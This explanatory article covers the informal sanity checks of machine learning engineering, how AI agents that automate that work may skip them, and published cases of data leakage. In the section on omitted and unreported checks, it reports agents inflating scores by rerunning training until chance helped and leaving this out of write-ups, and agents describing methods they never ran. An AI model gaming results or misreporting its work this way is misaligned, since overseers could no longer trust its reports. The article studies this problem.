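# Which informal checks are lost when AI agents automate machine learning engineering

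## What are tacit checks, and what work do agents now do?

Machine learning engineering is the work of building programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Skilled practitioners make tacit checks, which are tests and inspections done out of habit, without instructions and often without a record. They scroll through the data before training, rerun an experiment to see whether the gain comes back, and look for a mistake when a result seems too good. Few job descriptions or published methods mention these habits. ML agents, which are language models that write and run code in a loop to build, train or study other models, now do a large and growing part of machine learning engineering. Whether they also make the tacit checks is harder to measure.

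### How a model is built and judged

Suppose a team is building a model to flag pneumonia in chest X-rays and has 10,000 images with doctors' labels. It fits the model to 8,000 of them, the training set. Software compares the model's answer on each image with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next answer is a little closer. The team tries many versions and chooses between them using another 1,000 images, the validation set. It leaves the last 1,000, the test set, untouched until the end, then scores the chosen version on them once to estimate how well it will do on new patients.

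The team needs both held-out sets because the score used to choose a version tends to overstate how accurate that version is. Suppose the team has fifty equally good versions, each right for about 90% of new patients. When accuracy is measured on 1,000 images, chance alone typically moves it by about one percentage point. If the fifty versions made their errors independently, the luckiest would score about 92%, and the team would pick it and wrongly believe it had gained two points. The test set played no part in the choice, so the chosen version would still score about 90% on it on average. This holds only if nobody chooses again after seeing the test score.

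A metric is the number the team uses to judge a model, in this case accuracy. A baseline is a simple method that the model should beat. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, a program that always answers "healthy" is also 90% accurate, so a 90% score doesn't show that any of the team's fifty models can detect pneumonia. The random seed is the number that starts the software's random number generator, and it determines things like the model's starting state and the order of the images. The same recipe with another seed gives a slightly different model and score, a variation called seed noise.

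### Why the errors are silent

A mistake in ordinary software often stops the program. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, warned that a misconfigured neural network, by contrast, usually trains without an error message and works a bit worse. In one of his examples, an engineer mirrors the training images left to right but forgets to mirror the labels. The network can still perform well because it can learn to spot the mirrored images and flip its own answers. In another, an engineer means to limit the size of the model's corrections but limits the error measure instead, which makes the network ignore unusual examples during training. The score in such cases ends up somewhat lower than it should be, and someone without a firm idea of what score to expect has no reason to look for a mistake.

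A different bug on Karpathy's list raises the score. Because an index is off by one, a model that should predict the next item in a sequence receives that item as input and only has to copy it. Training goes smoothly and the score is excellent, so an engineer who judges by the score alone will keep the bug and discard the correct version. This is a case of leakage, in which information that would be unavailable in real use gets into training or selection and inflates the result. Leakage is why so many of the habits involve distrusting good results.

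### Why few people write the checks down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people recognise a face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, testing whether an agent that reproduces astronomy research from start to finish restores the methodological steps that the publications leave out.

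Most tacit checks, unlike Polanyi's tacit knowledge, are easy to put into words. Karpathy wrote down dozens of them, though he remarked that the process behind them is "not very often documented". It is harder to write down what should trigger a check, such as which of a hundred plots deserves a second look or when a result is suspiciously good for a particular dataset.

Papers omit tacit checks because a check that finds nothing gives the author nothing to report, while a check that finds a bug leads to a repair, and the paper then describes the repaired system. Instructions omit them because the writer has in mind a competent colleague who would make the checks anyway. It isn't safe to assume that an agent's training has given it the same habit. Current models can very likely recite guides like Karpathy's, which are on the open web, but being able to recite a check doesn't mean a model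 will carry it out.

The person in charge also cannot count on the agent to notice when it lacks tacit knowledge. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of coding agents in specialised software, lists this unawareness among the properties of tacit knowledge. In the case it describes, the agent did not know about an undocumented agreement between components. It finished with full confidence and submitted a tidy implementation that failed every test. Tests exposed the problem in that case, but a training pipeline with leaked data may have no test that would catch the leak.

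### One cycle of an agent's work

Karpathy also provided one of the simplest examples of an ML agent at work. In his *autoresearch*, from March 2026, a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model overnight. The table lists the five steps of the loop, as given by Data Science Dojo, and the point in each where an experienced person would probably have paused.

| Step | What the agent does | Where a person would pause |
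|---|---|---|
| Read the task | Reads a file of plain-English instructions and the training code, 630 lines in all | To open the data and look for duplicates or wrong labels |
| Write code | Decides on a change and edits the training code | To print what goes into the model after the edit |
| Run it | Starts a five-minute training run and sends all output to a log file | To watch the error fall and see whether it jumps |
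| Read the score | Extracts two numbers, the validation score and the peak memory use | To ask whether the gain is plausible, read some outputs, try another seed |
| Revise | Keeps the change if the score improved, otherwise restores the old code, then starts again | To ask whether the change helped for the expected reason |

The instruction file includes the line "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", as quoted by Verdent, a vendor of coding tools. The agent could still read far more of the log, but the basic loop needs only two numbers from it. At about twelve experiments an hour, the rate given in the explainer *karpathy/autoresearch*, no person is going to read the rest.

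Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training time, and that the same changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. This result only partly conflicts with Karpathy's 2019 warning that a "fast and furious" approach to training networks "only leads to suffering". The agent had no permission to edit the file that handles the data and the evaluation, so before the loop began, a person had already settled the parts where leakage most easily gets in. The trial on a larger model was also a check from outside the loop.

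Other agents have less decided for them in advance. FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 tasks described in *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026), gives the agent a task description, a few validation samples, twelve hours of computer time and a budget of $10, $50 or $200. The agent finds its own data, chooses the design, rents the hardware, trains the model and decides which saved version to submit. It therefore also decides whether to make each pause in the right-hand column.

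### How much of the work agents do

At the leading AI companies, agents already work more hours than people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation in mid-August. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a summary of a second OpenAI report from November. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

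Hours and lines of code measure activity, not results. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimates that agents working without help finished 46% of delegated tasks of two to four human hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated during this period, so better models may not explain the whole rise. By Anthropic's index, which partly relies on Claude's own ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision.

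Agents' success varies greatly with the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The 79% is partly reassuring, but a check that a researcher delegates is no longer tacit, because somebody thought of it and asked for it.

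OpenAI writes that people still judge which results to pursue, and Anthropic lists "which results to trust" among the things humans do better for now. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar division in two case studies. The agents debugged their code and managed the hardware unaided, but lacked the judgment to see when feedback called for a change. In OpenAI's September data, people also intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Each intervention was a chance to notice something odd, and these chances become rarer as agents complete more tasks unaided.

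None of these figures measures how many checks were done. Anthropic scores a coding session as a success when a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. A session with a silent error would still count as a success if neither the user nor the judge noticed the error.

### Omitted, ignored and unreported checks

A check can drop out of an agent's work in three ways, and the X-ray model can illustrate them all.

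- **Omitted.** The agent divides the images at random and never asks whether pictures of the same patient landed in both the training set and the test set. Its code contains no such comparison.
- **Ignored.** The agent does compare the patient numbers, and the log shows 212 patients in both sets. It carries on to the next step and trains the model.
- **Unreported.** The agent trains the model with five seeds and gets accuracies from 88% to 94%. Its write-up gives 94% and mentions one run.

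In each case, the final report shows a high accuracy and no warning, but the causes differ, and so would the fixes. A reminder to compare patient numbers might help the agent that never thought to do so, but it would not help the agent that had already been shown the overlap.

Telling the cases apart requires reading the trace log, the full record of the agent's steps, code and outputs. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) notes that many failures don't show up in the report, since an agent may describe a method that its logs show it never ran. Its human experts therefore read the logs, code and data files as well as the reports. Outsiders can seldom do the same. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

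Real cases also mix the categories. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes two models that reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. The transcripts show that both recognised this inflated the score and did it anyway. One write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and the other left them out. An evaluator who saw only the write-ups might have wrongly attributed the inflated scores to ignorance of seed noise.

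Agents do sometimes check their own claims without being told to. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, summarises an experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed each other's studies for twelve weeks. In the first of those laboratories, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours, though nobody had required them to. It is unknown how many of the other 42 had anything to correct.

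### Why these are safety checks

People act on what these pipelines produce. If the X-ray model scored well because it was tested on patients from its training data, a hospital that relies on it will miss pneumonia in new patients. A safety classifier, a model that screens requests to an AI system for dangerous content, can score well because its test prompts were also in its training data, and then let through dangerous requests that are worded differently. When a test for a dangerous ability in an AI system breaks silently, it usually produces a low score, which suggests that the system is safe. Engineers who are used to distrusting high scores need to distrust low ones here, and a developer that doesn't may release a system it would otherwise have held back.

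Agents already do some of this safety research. Anthropic had Claude-based agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 worth of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which nobody could have known from the 97% figure.

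## Which checks do experienced practitioners make unasked?

Papers leave out tacit checks, so the best record of them is in the guides practitioners write for colleagues and students. Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) puts many of them in order. Phillip Isola, a computer vision researcher, gave a similar list in a 2024 lecture at MIT. He took some of his tips from Karpathy's posts, so the two lists are not fully independent.

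Guides show what experienced people recommend, which may be more than they do, and there is less evidence about actual practice. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed four academic researchers about how they debug. Participants often had to check the dimensions of their data by hand at several stages, and some relied more on print statements and small trial runs than on specialised tools. One complained that tutorials cover building models but not debugging them. Four interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, but they suggest that people learn these checks on the job.

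### Before training

Experienced practitioners read raw examples before writing any model code. Karpathy spends hours scanning thousands of them, and has found duplicates in one case and corrupted images and labels in another. He then sorts the data by properties such as label type or size and looks at the extremes, where he almost always finds a bug. A team with 10,000 chest X-rays might find that some images are sideways, or that one hospital's patients are all labeled "healthy", regardless of what their X-rays show, because an export failed.

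In *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (2025), Ehud Reiter, who researches language technology, recommends looking at samples of the data, the model's outputs and the evaluation's outputs for anything strange. He says an hour or two of this can be enough to catch many problems. One of his doctoral students read some of the training data for a research competition she was considering and found that much of it made no sense. They agreed that taking part would waste her time. Even widely used datasets can have such problems, and Reiter cites a finding that about 10% of MMLU, a popular test of language models, was wrong.

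The guides differ on whether to inspect the test set. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) warns against looking closely at test data at this stage, because patterns noticed there can influence the model's design, leaving no unseen data to test those choices. Reiter includes test data in his inspection. A team can follow both by having someone, ideally a person who isn't designing the model, check the test images only for broken files and wrong labels.

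Counting the examples in each class takes one line of code. Every class should appear in similar proportions in the training, validation and test sets, and the counts show whether a class is missing or unevenly split. Several later checks also use these counts.

No image, and in medicine no patient, should appear in both the training set and the test set. Searching for exact copies takes minutes, since software can compare a short fingerprint of each file. Resized or cropped copies need a similarity search and a threshold for what counts as a duplicate. DataRobot's *Running Code and Failing Models* (2021) reports that in SARCOS, a dataset about the movements of a robot arm, 4,445 of the 4,449 test examples were also in the training set. More than a hundred academic papers had used the dataset. DataRobot sells software that guards against such mistakes, so it has an interest in showing that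 people miss them, but anyone can verify the overlap by comparing the two sets.

Checking when each feature (a piece of information the model receives) becomes known takes more knowledge. Suppose the X-ray team adds hospital records, and one column lists antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe them after diagnosing pneumonia, so the column nearly reveals the label, but it is still empty when the model has to make its prediction. Software can flag a column that predicts the label unusually well, and *bioLeak* (2026) describes a package for the R programming language that does this. But a strong predictor may be legitimate, and finding out requires talking to someone who knows how the hospital fills in its records.

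Dates need the same care. A textbook exercise on bulldozer auction prices, which DataRobot also examined, was meant to train a model on sales before November 2011 and test it on later ones. A coding mistake let later sales into the training data. The code ran without errors, and the blog's author looked for a mistake only because he could not match the book's score.

The scoring code needs its own check, because a bug missed before training will distort every later decision based on its scores. Before training a model, the Hugging Face team confirms that its evaluation code reproduces the published scores of existing models (*The Smol Training Playbook*, 2025). When a test asks for free-form answers, the team also reads a few to check that the code extracts the right part.

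### In the first minutes of a run

The loss is the error measure that training tries to reduce. For a model that sorts examples into classes, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, averaged over the examples. An untrained model has no reason to prefer any class. With *n* classes it should give each a probability of about 1/*n*, so the loss should start near

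−ln(1/*n*) = ln *n*

A classifier that guesses uniformly has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, on ten balanced classes and about 0.69 on two. Isola tells his students to memorise both numbers, because a beginner may mistake a two-class loss of 0.69 for a good result.

With unbalanced classes, Karpathy advises setting the last layer so that the model starts by predicting the true class frequencies. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, the loss then starts at −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9), or about 0.33. Comparing the first loss with its expected value takes seconds. On a ten-class problem, where the expected value is about 2.3, a first loss of 6 means the untrained model is confidently wrong, often because the inputs or starting weights are badly scaled. A first loss of 1.15, half the expected value, would suggest the code divides by the wrong number of examples.

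The next test is whether the model can memorise a few examples. Karpathy trains on a single small batch, with as few as two examples, until the loss reaches its minimum, usually zero, and plots the predictions beside the labels to check that they agree. A working setup passes within minutes. Failure means a bug, such as weights that never update or a learning rate (the size of each correction) that is far too low. Passing is weaker evidence, because neural networks can memorise even random labels, as Isola reminds his class. A model will learn two X-rays with swapped labels as easily as two with correct labels.

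Training on blank inputs shows whether the model uses its data. The engineer replaces every image with zeros and starts a short run. The model can then learn only how common each class is, so in the pneumonia example the loss settles near 0.33. Training on the real images should bring the loss clearly lower. If it doesn't, the model is learning nothing from them, perhaps because an earlier step erased them.

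Karpathy has a less familiar test for information that reaches the wrong place. Training uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to calculate how much each number in the network affects it. An engineer can temporarily replace the loss with the model's output for one example and check that only that example's own inputs affect it. The test exposes code that accidentally mixes examples in a batch, a fault that is easy to miss because the network usually learns to ignore the stray data and trains fairly well. It also catches Karpathy's off-by-one leak in seconds, with a few lines of code.

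### While the model trains

A healthy loss curve falls quickly, then more slowly, without wild jumps. Strong jitter often means the learning rate is too high. If the validation loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model has begun to memorise its training examples. Checking the curve takes a minute but can require years of experience. When the Hugging Face team switched to a new program for loading data, the loss looked slightly noisier than before. This reminded them of a shuffling bug from a few years earlier, so they checked and found that the new program read each document from start to finish, which meant one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch.

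A smooth loss curve is weak evidence that training is correct. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Plumbline* that a falling loss shows that a language model is fitting the text it receives, not that the text and its labels are right. Their system at Amazon checks the training of newly released models part by part. Across five models and three training frameworks, it found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent, meaning the run continued without an error message while the loss fell.

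Both Karpathy and Isola look at the data immediately before it enters the model, because a later step can ruin data that was fine on disk. Image files commonly store brightness as a number from 0 to 255. If the code expects values from 0 to 1 and cuts off anything higher, every pixel that isn't completely black becomes white, and the model trains on nearly blank images. Isola catches such errors with a short function that prints the data's type, dimensions, minimum, maximum, mean and variance. He calls it throughout his code, especially on the line before the model runs.

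Karpathy goes further and turns the numbers back into pictures, which he calls the only "source of truth". For a language model, the equivalent is to turn the numbers back into text and see which words count towards the loss. Inspecting a few batches by hand takes minutes. Wen and colleagues automate this step by comparing every row with a reference built from the model's official formatting rules.

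Looking at outputs during training can explain an ambiguous curve. Isola once trained simulated ants to chase each other. The predators' reward rose a little and then levelled off because the ants were falling over and could not get up. The curve could have looked the same if the task were simply hard.

Sometimes the only sign of trouble is that a model improves more slowly than it should. When Hugging Face's team trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), nothing in the logs looked wrong for two days. But after about a trillion tokens, or word pieces, the model was scoring worse than the team's older 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the same point. Although the loss was still falling and the scores were still rising, the team investigated and found that processors sharing the work had all used the same random seed, so parts of the model had started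 out correlated when they should have been independent.

They restarted the run. The reset and debugging used 46,080 hours of processor time, a sixth of what the main run used. They would probably have lost more if they had not kept the older model's intermediate scores, because they had no other way to tell how well the new one should be doing.

### After training

Experienced practitioners first check that a finished model beats a trivial baseline, such as a program that always predicts "healthy". If 50 of the 1,000 patients in a test set are ill, that program is 95% accurate. A model that finds 40 of the 50 and raises 60 false alarms is only 93% accurate, although it is far more useful. The comparison takes seconds and shows when accuracy is the wrong metric. Lones recommends alternatives such as the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely predictions match the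 true classes and is near zero for a model that guesses at random.

Shuffling the labels tests more of the pipeline. The team reassigns the training labels at random, retrains the model and scores it as usual. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so the score should fall to chance. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow that helps scientists who don't program to use published models, recommends the test when a score is higher than expected. If the pipeline is sound, the MCC should be near 0 and the ROC-AUC near 0.5. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A much higher score suggests leakage or an error in the training or evaluation code.

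When practitioners shuffle the labels to check a model, they need to look at its loss on held-out data, because the training loss falls whether the labels are real or shuffled. *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026) describes a network that used brain scans to predict how well people can rotate shapes in their minds. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the network memorised the false ones, and only its loss on new people moved towards chance. They concluded that the original result reflected real brain anatomy and not a spurious correlation.

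A model can drop to chance on shuffled labels even if it relied on a shortcut, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything in the scan, including the shortcut. The test would miss the antibiotics column for the same reason. It would also miss a duplicated X-ray, because the copy in the training set would now carry a random label. The test does catch a pipeline that uses labels where it shouldn't. For example, it catches code that picks the most predictive columns from the whole dataset before setting the test set aside, provided the team shuffles the labels before that step. *bioLeak* describes shuffling as "diagnostic rather than dispositive" and combines it with other checks. Its worked example uses 50 shuffles, which can mean training the model 50 more times.

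A new method should also have to beat a well-tuned version of the old one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's numbers during training. Many had appeared to train models much faster than AdamW, the standard choice, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned every method carefully. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline and recommends comparable tuning budgets for all methods.

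Baselines can also have bugs. In the first public code for Pix2Pix, Isola's best-known project, one baseline subtracted the average of each batch from the data. Each batch contained only one example, so the result was zero and the new method won easily. The new method still won after he fixed the bug, but the faulty comparison was public for a while. Tuning the baseline properly can double the amount of tuning, and the person who does it has little to gain, since it can only leave their own result unchanged or make it look smaller.

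Practitioners find out which parts of a system matter by removing them one at a time, a procedure called ablation. If the score doesn't fall when a component is removed, the component isn't helping, and its author may have credited it with an improvement that came from elsewhere. Isola's rule is to add parts until the system works and then remove them until it stops working. Karpathy adds one source of information at a time and checks that each brings the gain he expected. Both methods need at least one extra run for each part, which can add up to a lot of computing. Hugging Face's team ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, using 115,200 hours of processor time, about 42% as much as the main run.

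Reading a model's errors takes about an hour and can show where it fails as well as how often. One researcher Zohra and Johnson interviewed found that a model did especially badly on names that sounded like they came from a certain ethnic group, a pattern that an average score would have hidden. The researcher then found more data with such names and retrained the model.

It is worth checking the correct answers too. Isola describes a network that seemed to detect cancer in chest scans very accurately but was responding to a letter R in the corner of the image. He recalls that the R probably indicated which hospital the scan came from. The shortcut gave correct answers on that hospital's scans, so someone who read only the mistakes could easily have missed it.

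Experienced engineers check whether a gain was luck by training the model several times with different random seeds. Five seeds take five times as much computing as one. Lones advises keeping each score as well as the average. A convincing gain is large compared with the variation in scores between seeds. When debugging, Karpathy instead keeps the seed fixed so that the same code gives the same result twice.

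The last habit is to look for a bug when a result is surprising. One of Reiter's students got 100% accuracy from a simple model on a difficult task. Reiter told him the cause was probably data contamination, meaning that the training data included test examples. In another case, two systems had identical scores, and Reiter's group found a bug in the code that prepared the systems' outputs for evaluation. A program that only checked whether scores were valid would not have flagged either result.

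Checking a result against expectations takes no extra time until a result looks wrong, and then the investigation may take hours. The check only works if the practitioner has an expectation before the result arrives. Karpathy, for example, predicts what each experiment will show, and if the prediction fails, he investigates until he finds the reason.

### What each check demands

Some checks are mechanical tests, with a pass mark that someone can write down in advance, so a script can run them. Checking the loss at the start of training is one of these, because simple arithmetic gives the expected value. Other checks require judgement based on knowledge of the domain, such as what a normal X-ray looks like or when a hospital fills in a form. Others depend on an expectation, usually formed on earlier projects, of how well this kind of model should do on this kind of problem.

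Some checks can be only partly automated. A script can find exact duplicates, but a person may have to decide whether two similar images count as copies. A script can also confirm that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but not that the picture is the one the team meant to use. One of Zohra and Johnson's interviewees made a similar distinction, saying that a tool can check the dimensions of data, while "deeper issues require human intervention".

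| What it demands | Check | Healthy result | Fault it exposes | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical test | Count the classes | Similar proportions in every set | Missing classes, lopsided splits | Seconds |
| Mechanical test | Search for duplicates | No example or patient in both training and test sets | Leakage through copies | Minutes |
| Mechanical test | Reproduce a published score | Close match | Bugs in the scoring code | One evaluation |
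| Mechanical test | Compare the first loss with its expected value | About ln *n* for *n* balanced classes | Bad scaling, wrong averaging | Seconds |
| Mechanical test | Overfit one small batch | Loss close to zero | Broken training code | Minutes |
| Mechanical test | Train with blank inputs | Clearly worse than with real data | A model that ignores its inputs | One short run |
| Mechanical test | Trace which inputs affect an output | Only the permitted ones | Mixed examples, access to the answer | Seconds |
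| Mechanical test | Compare with a trivial baseline | Clear improvement | High accuracy that means nothing | Seconds |
| Mechanical test | Shuffle the labels | Test score at chance | Misuse of labels in the pipeline | One to 50 full runs |
| Mechanical test | Tune the baseline equally hard | The gain remains | An unfair comparison | Up to double the tuning |
| Mechanical test | Remove components one at a time | The score falls | Useless parts, misplaced credit | One run per component |
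| Mechanical test | Rerun with new seeds | Gain large compared with the variation | Luck | One run per seed |
| Judgement about the domain | Read raw examples | Labels match what a person sees | Wrong labels, corrupted files | Hours |
| Judgement about the domain | Ask when each feature becomes known | Available before the prediction | Leakage from the future | A talk with an expert |
| Judgement about the domain | View the data as it enters the model | It looks as intended | Faulty preparation of the data | Minutes |
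| Judgement about the domain | Read errors and some correct answers | Understandable mistakes, sound reasons | Shortcuts, groups that the model fails | About an hour |
| Expectation of the result | Read the loss curves and interim scores | Steady progress, in line with earlier runs | Instability, silent bugs | Minutes per look |
| Expectation of the result | Look for a bug when a result is surprising | The result survives the search | Leakage, contamination, evaluation bugs | Hours, when needed |

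## How often did human researchers miss these problems?

Nobody logs the checks that researchers make before they publish, so the closest thing to a human baseline is the set of published errors that other researchers later found by rereading papers, inspecting code and rerunning experiments. These include many cases of leakage.

### The published record of leakage

The largest collection of such cases is in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), from Princeton University. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The reviews came from 17 fields, including medicine, genomics, satellite imaging and computer security. All 22 reported leakage, in a total of 294 papers.

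Kapoor and Narayanan call this total a lower bound. Different fields use different names for the same mistakes, which made a systematic search difficult. Most of the reviewers also read only the papers, not the code. As of May 2024, the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers.

Twenty of the 41 reviews give both the number of papers examined and the number affected. In total, 560 of 1,014 papers were affected, or 55%. The rate varies widely, from 156 of 171 papers in a review of legal research to 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging. The 55% may be too high for science as a whole, because people tend to review a field when they already suspect a problem. It may also be too low, because leaks are often visible only in the code. The counts also depend on judgement. An earlier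 version of the study, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), counted all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected, while the 2024 list counts 16.

### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types. In the first four rows of the table, the team failed to keep the training and test data apart. In the fifth, the model used a feature it should not have had. In the last three, the test set did not match the cases the paper made claims about.

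| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The team scores the model on its own training data | None of the 15 papers in a review of research on family relations had a separate test set |
| Preparation before the split | Steps such as filling in missing values draw on test data | A team copies rare cases to balance the classes, then splits the data, so copies land on both sides |
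| Feature selection before the split | Test labels help to decide which columns the model gets | A team picks the genes that best predict a disease in all its patients, then sets some of those patients aside for testing |
| Duplicates | The same example is in both sets | Nearly every test example in the SARCOS robot-arm data was also in the training set |
| Illegitimate features | A feature stands in for the answer | A model for predicting high blood pressure received a list of blood pressure drugs |
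| Temporal leakage | The model learns from data later than the test data | A model learns from the wars of the 1990s and then "predicts" those of the 1980s |
| Dependent examples | Related examples are on both sides of the split | A model meant for new patients faced test images from patients in its training data |
| Sampling bias | The test set leaves out part of the population | An autism study excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

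Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage because it also makes a model look better than it is, although it doesn't give the model information about the answers, as leakage usually does. Excluding it would probably not change the total much, because only one of the 41 reviews found sampling bias alone, and that review covered three papers.

### The civil war papers

For decades, political scientists modeled civil war with logistic regression, which gives each feature, such as a country's income, one weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. From 2016 on, several papers reported that more complex models did far better, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Some reported ROC-AUC scores were above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* (2024) that such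 a number "should sound facially impossible". The leakage behind these scores drew them to the subject.

Kapoor and Narayanan searched the literature from 2016 to May 2021 and found 124 papers. Twelve of these predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code for these twelve and reran the analyses with any errors fixed. They found errors in four papers, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals in the field.

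The first was by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016). Over 95% of the values in their test set were missing, which the paper didn't mention, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there. They filled the gaps with software that estimates each missing value from the other columns. They ran it on the training and test data together and left the answer, war or peace, among the columns it could use. A test row labeled "peace" therefore received values typical of peaceful cases in the training data, and the model could infer the label from them.

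This leak helped the random forest more than logistic regression. For example, the software gave peaceful cases very similar values for agricultural exports as a share of the economy. A random forest can learn that a value within a narrow band means peace, while logistic regression can only learn that higher values make war more or less likely. The leak therefore raised the scores and produced a false ranking of the methods.

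In a simulation with one feature and 2,000 artificial cases, Kapoor and Narayanan deleted a growing share of the values and filled in the gaps with the same software. The measured accuracy rose as they replaced more of the original values.

Two later papers, by Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019), inherited the leak by reusing the filled-in training data. Wang's paper was a critique of Muchlinski and colleagues. Neither it nor a second critique identified the problem, which remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply.

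The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), had a different fault. Its data included 17 columns that either encoded the answer or could change because of a war. One gave the war's duration and was blank when no war had broken out. There was also a visible clue to a second fault. One of the models scored almost exactly the same as a baseline that always predicts peace, because the authors had set it up in a way that made it always predict peace.

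| Paper | Metric | Best complex model, reported | Best logistic regression, reported | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | ROC-AUC | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | ROC-AUC | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | ROC-AUC | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

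After correction, logistic regression led in two papers, and the complex models led by 0.01 or less in the other two. Wang's small lead depended on mixing years across the training and test data. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on data from before 1988 and tested on the rest, logistic regression led by 0.80 to 0.77. On Kaufman and colleagues' data, predicting that each year's outcome would match the last was 97.5% accurate, which matched or beat every model.

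The corrected scores are not good estimates of how well anyone can predict civil war. In the first paper, 95% of the test values are still guesses, though the guesses no longer use the answers, and Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't endorse that approach. Their reanalysis removes the evidence that complex models are better, but it doesn't show that they can't be. They also note that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. Journal reviewers usually don't examine code, so they had little chance of finding them.

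### How much a leak adds

The effect of duplicates is easy to calculate. Suppose a model is right about 70% of new cases, but 30% of the test rows are also in the training set and the model has memorised them. It gets all of the copied rows right and 70% of the others, so its measured accuracy is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79

More generally, if a share *d* of the test rows are memorised copies and the true accuracy is *a*, the test overstates accuracy by *d*(1 − *a*), which is nine points in this example. The same copies would add only 1.5 points to the score of a model with a true accuracy of 95%, so this leak inflates the scores of weak models most. Scoring the model again on only the rows that have no copy gives its true accuracy of 70%.

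Real models don't memorise everything, so the size of a leak has to be measured in experiments. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared five leaks on eight small datasets, six public and two artificial. The models were logistic regression, random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a case from the most similar training examples. Sharma ran each leaky procedure and a clean one on the same split of the data, making 600 comparisons in total.

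The largest average gain, 2.4 points of ROC-AUC (hundredths on the 0-to-1 scale), came from target encoding, which replaces a category with the average outcome in that category. For example, a hospital's name might be replaced with the share of its patients who have pneumonia. If the team calculates these averages before splitting the data, each test patient's own diagnosis affects one of the model's inputs. The fewer patients a hospital has, the more each diagnosis affects its average. The gain was 5.9 points with about two examples per category and 0.6 with fifty, even though Sharma had made the categories at random and they contained no real information.

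Selecting features before the split added an average of 1.9 points, and copying 20% of the test rows into the training set added 1.5. The copied rows raised random forests' scores by 2.6 points and logistic regression's by 0.7, while selecting features early raised logistic regression's more. These averages may understate the danger, because models already scored above 0.98 on four of the datasets and had little room to improve.

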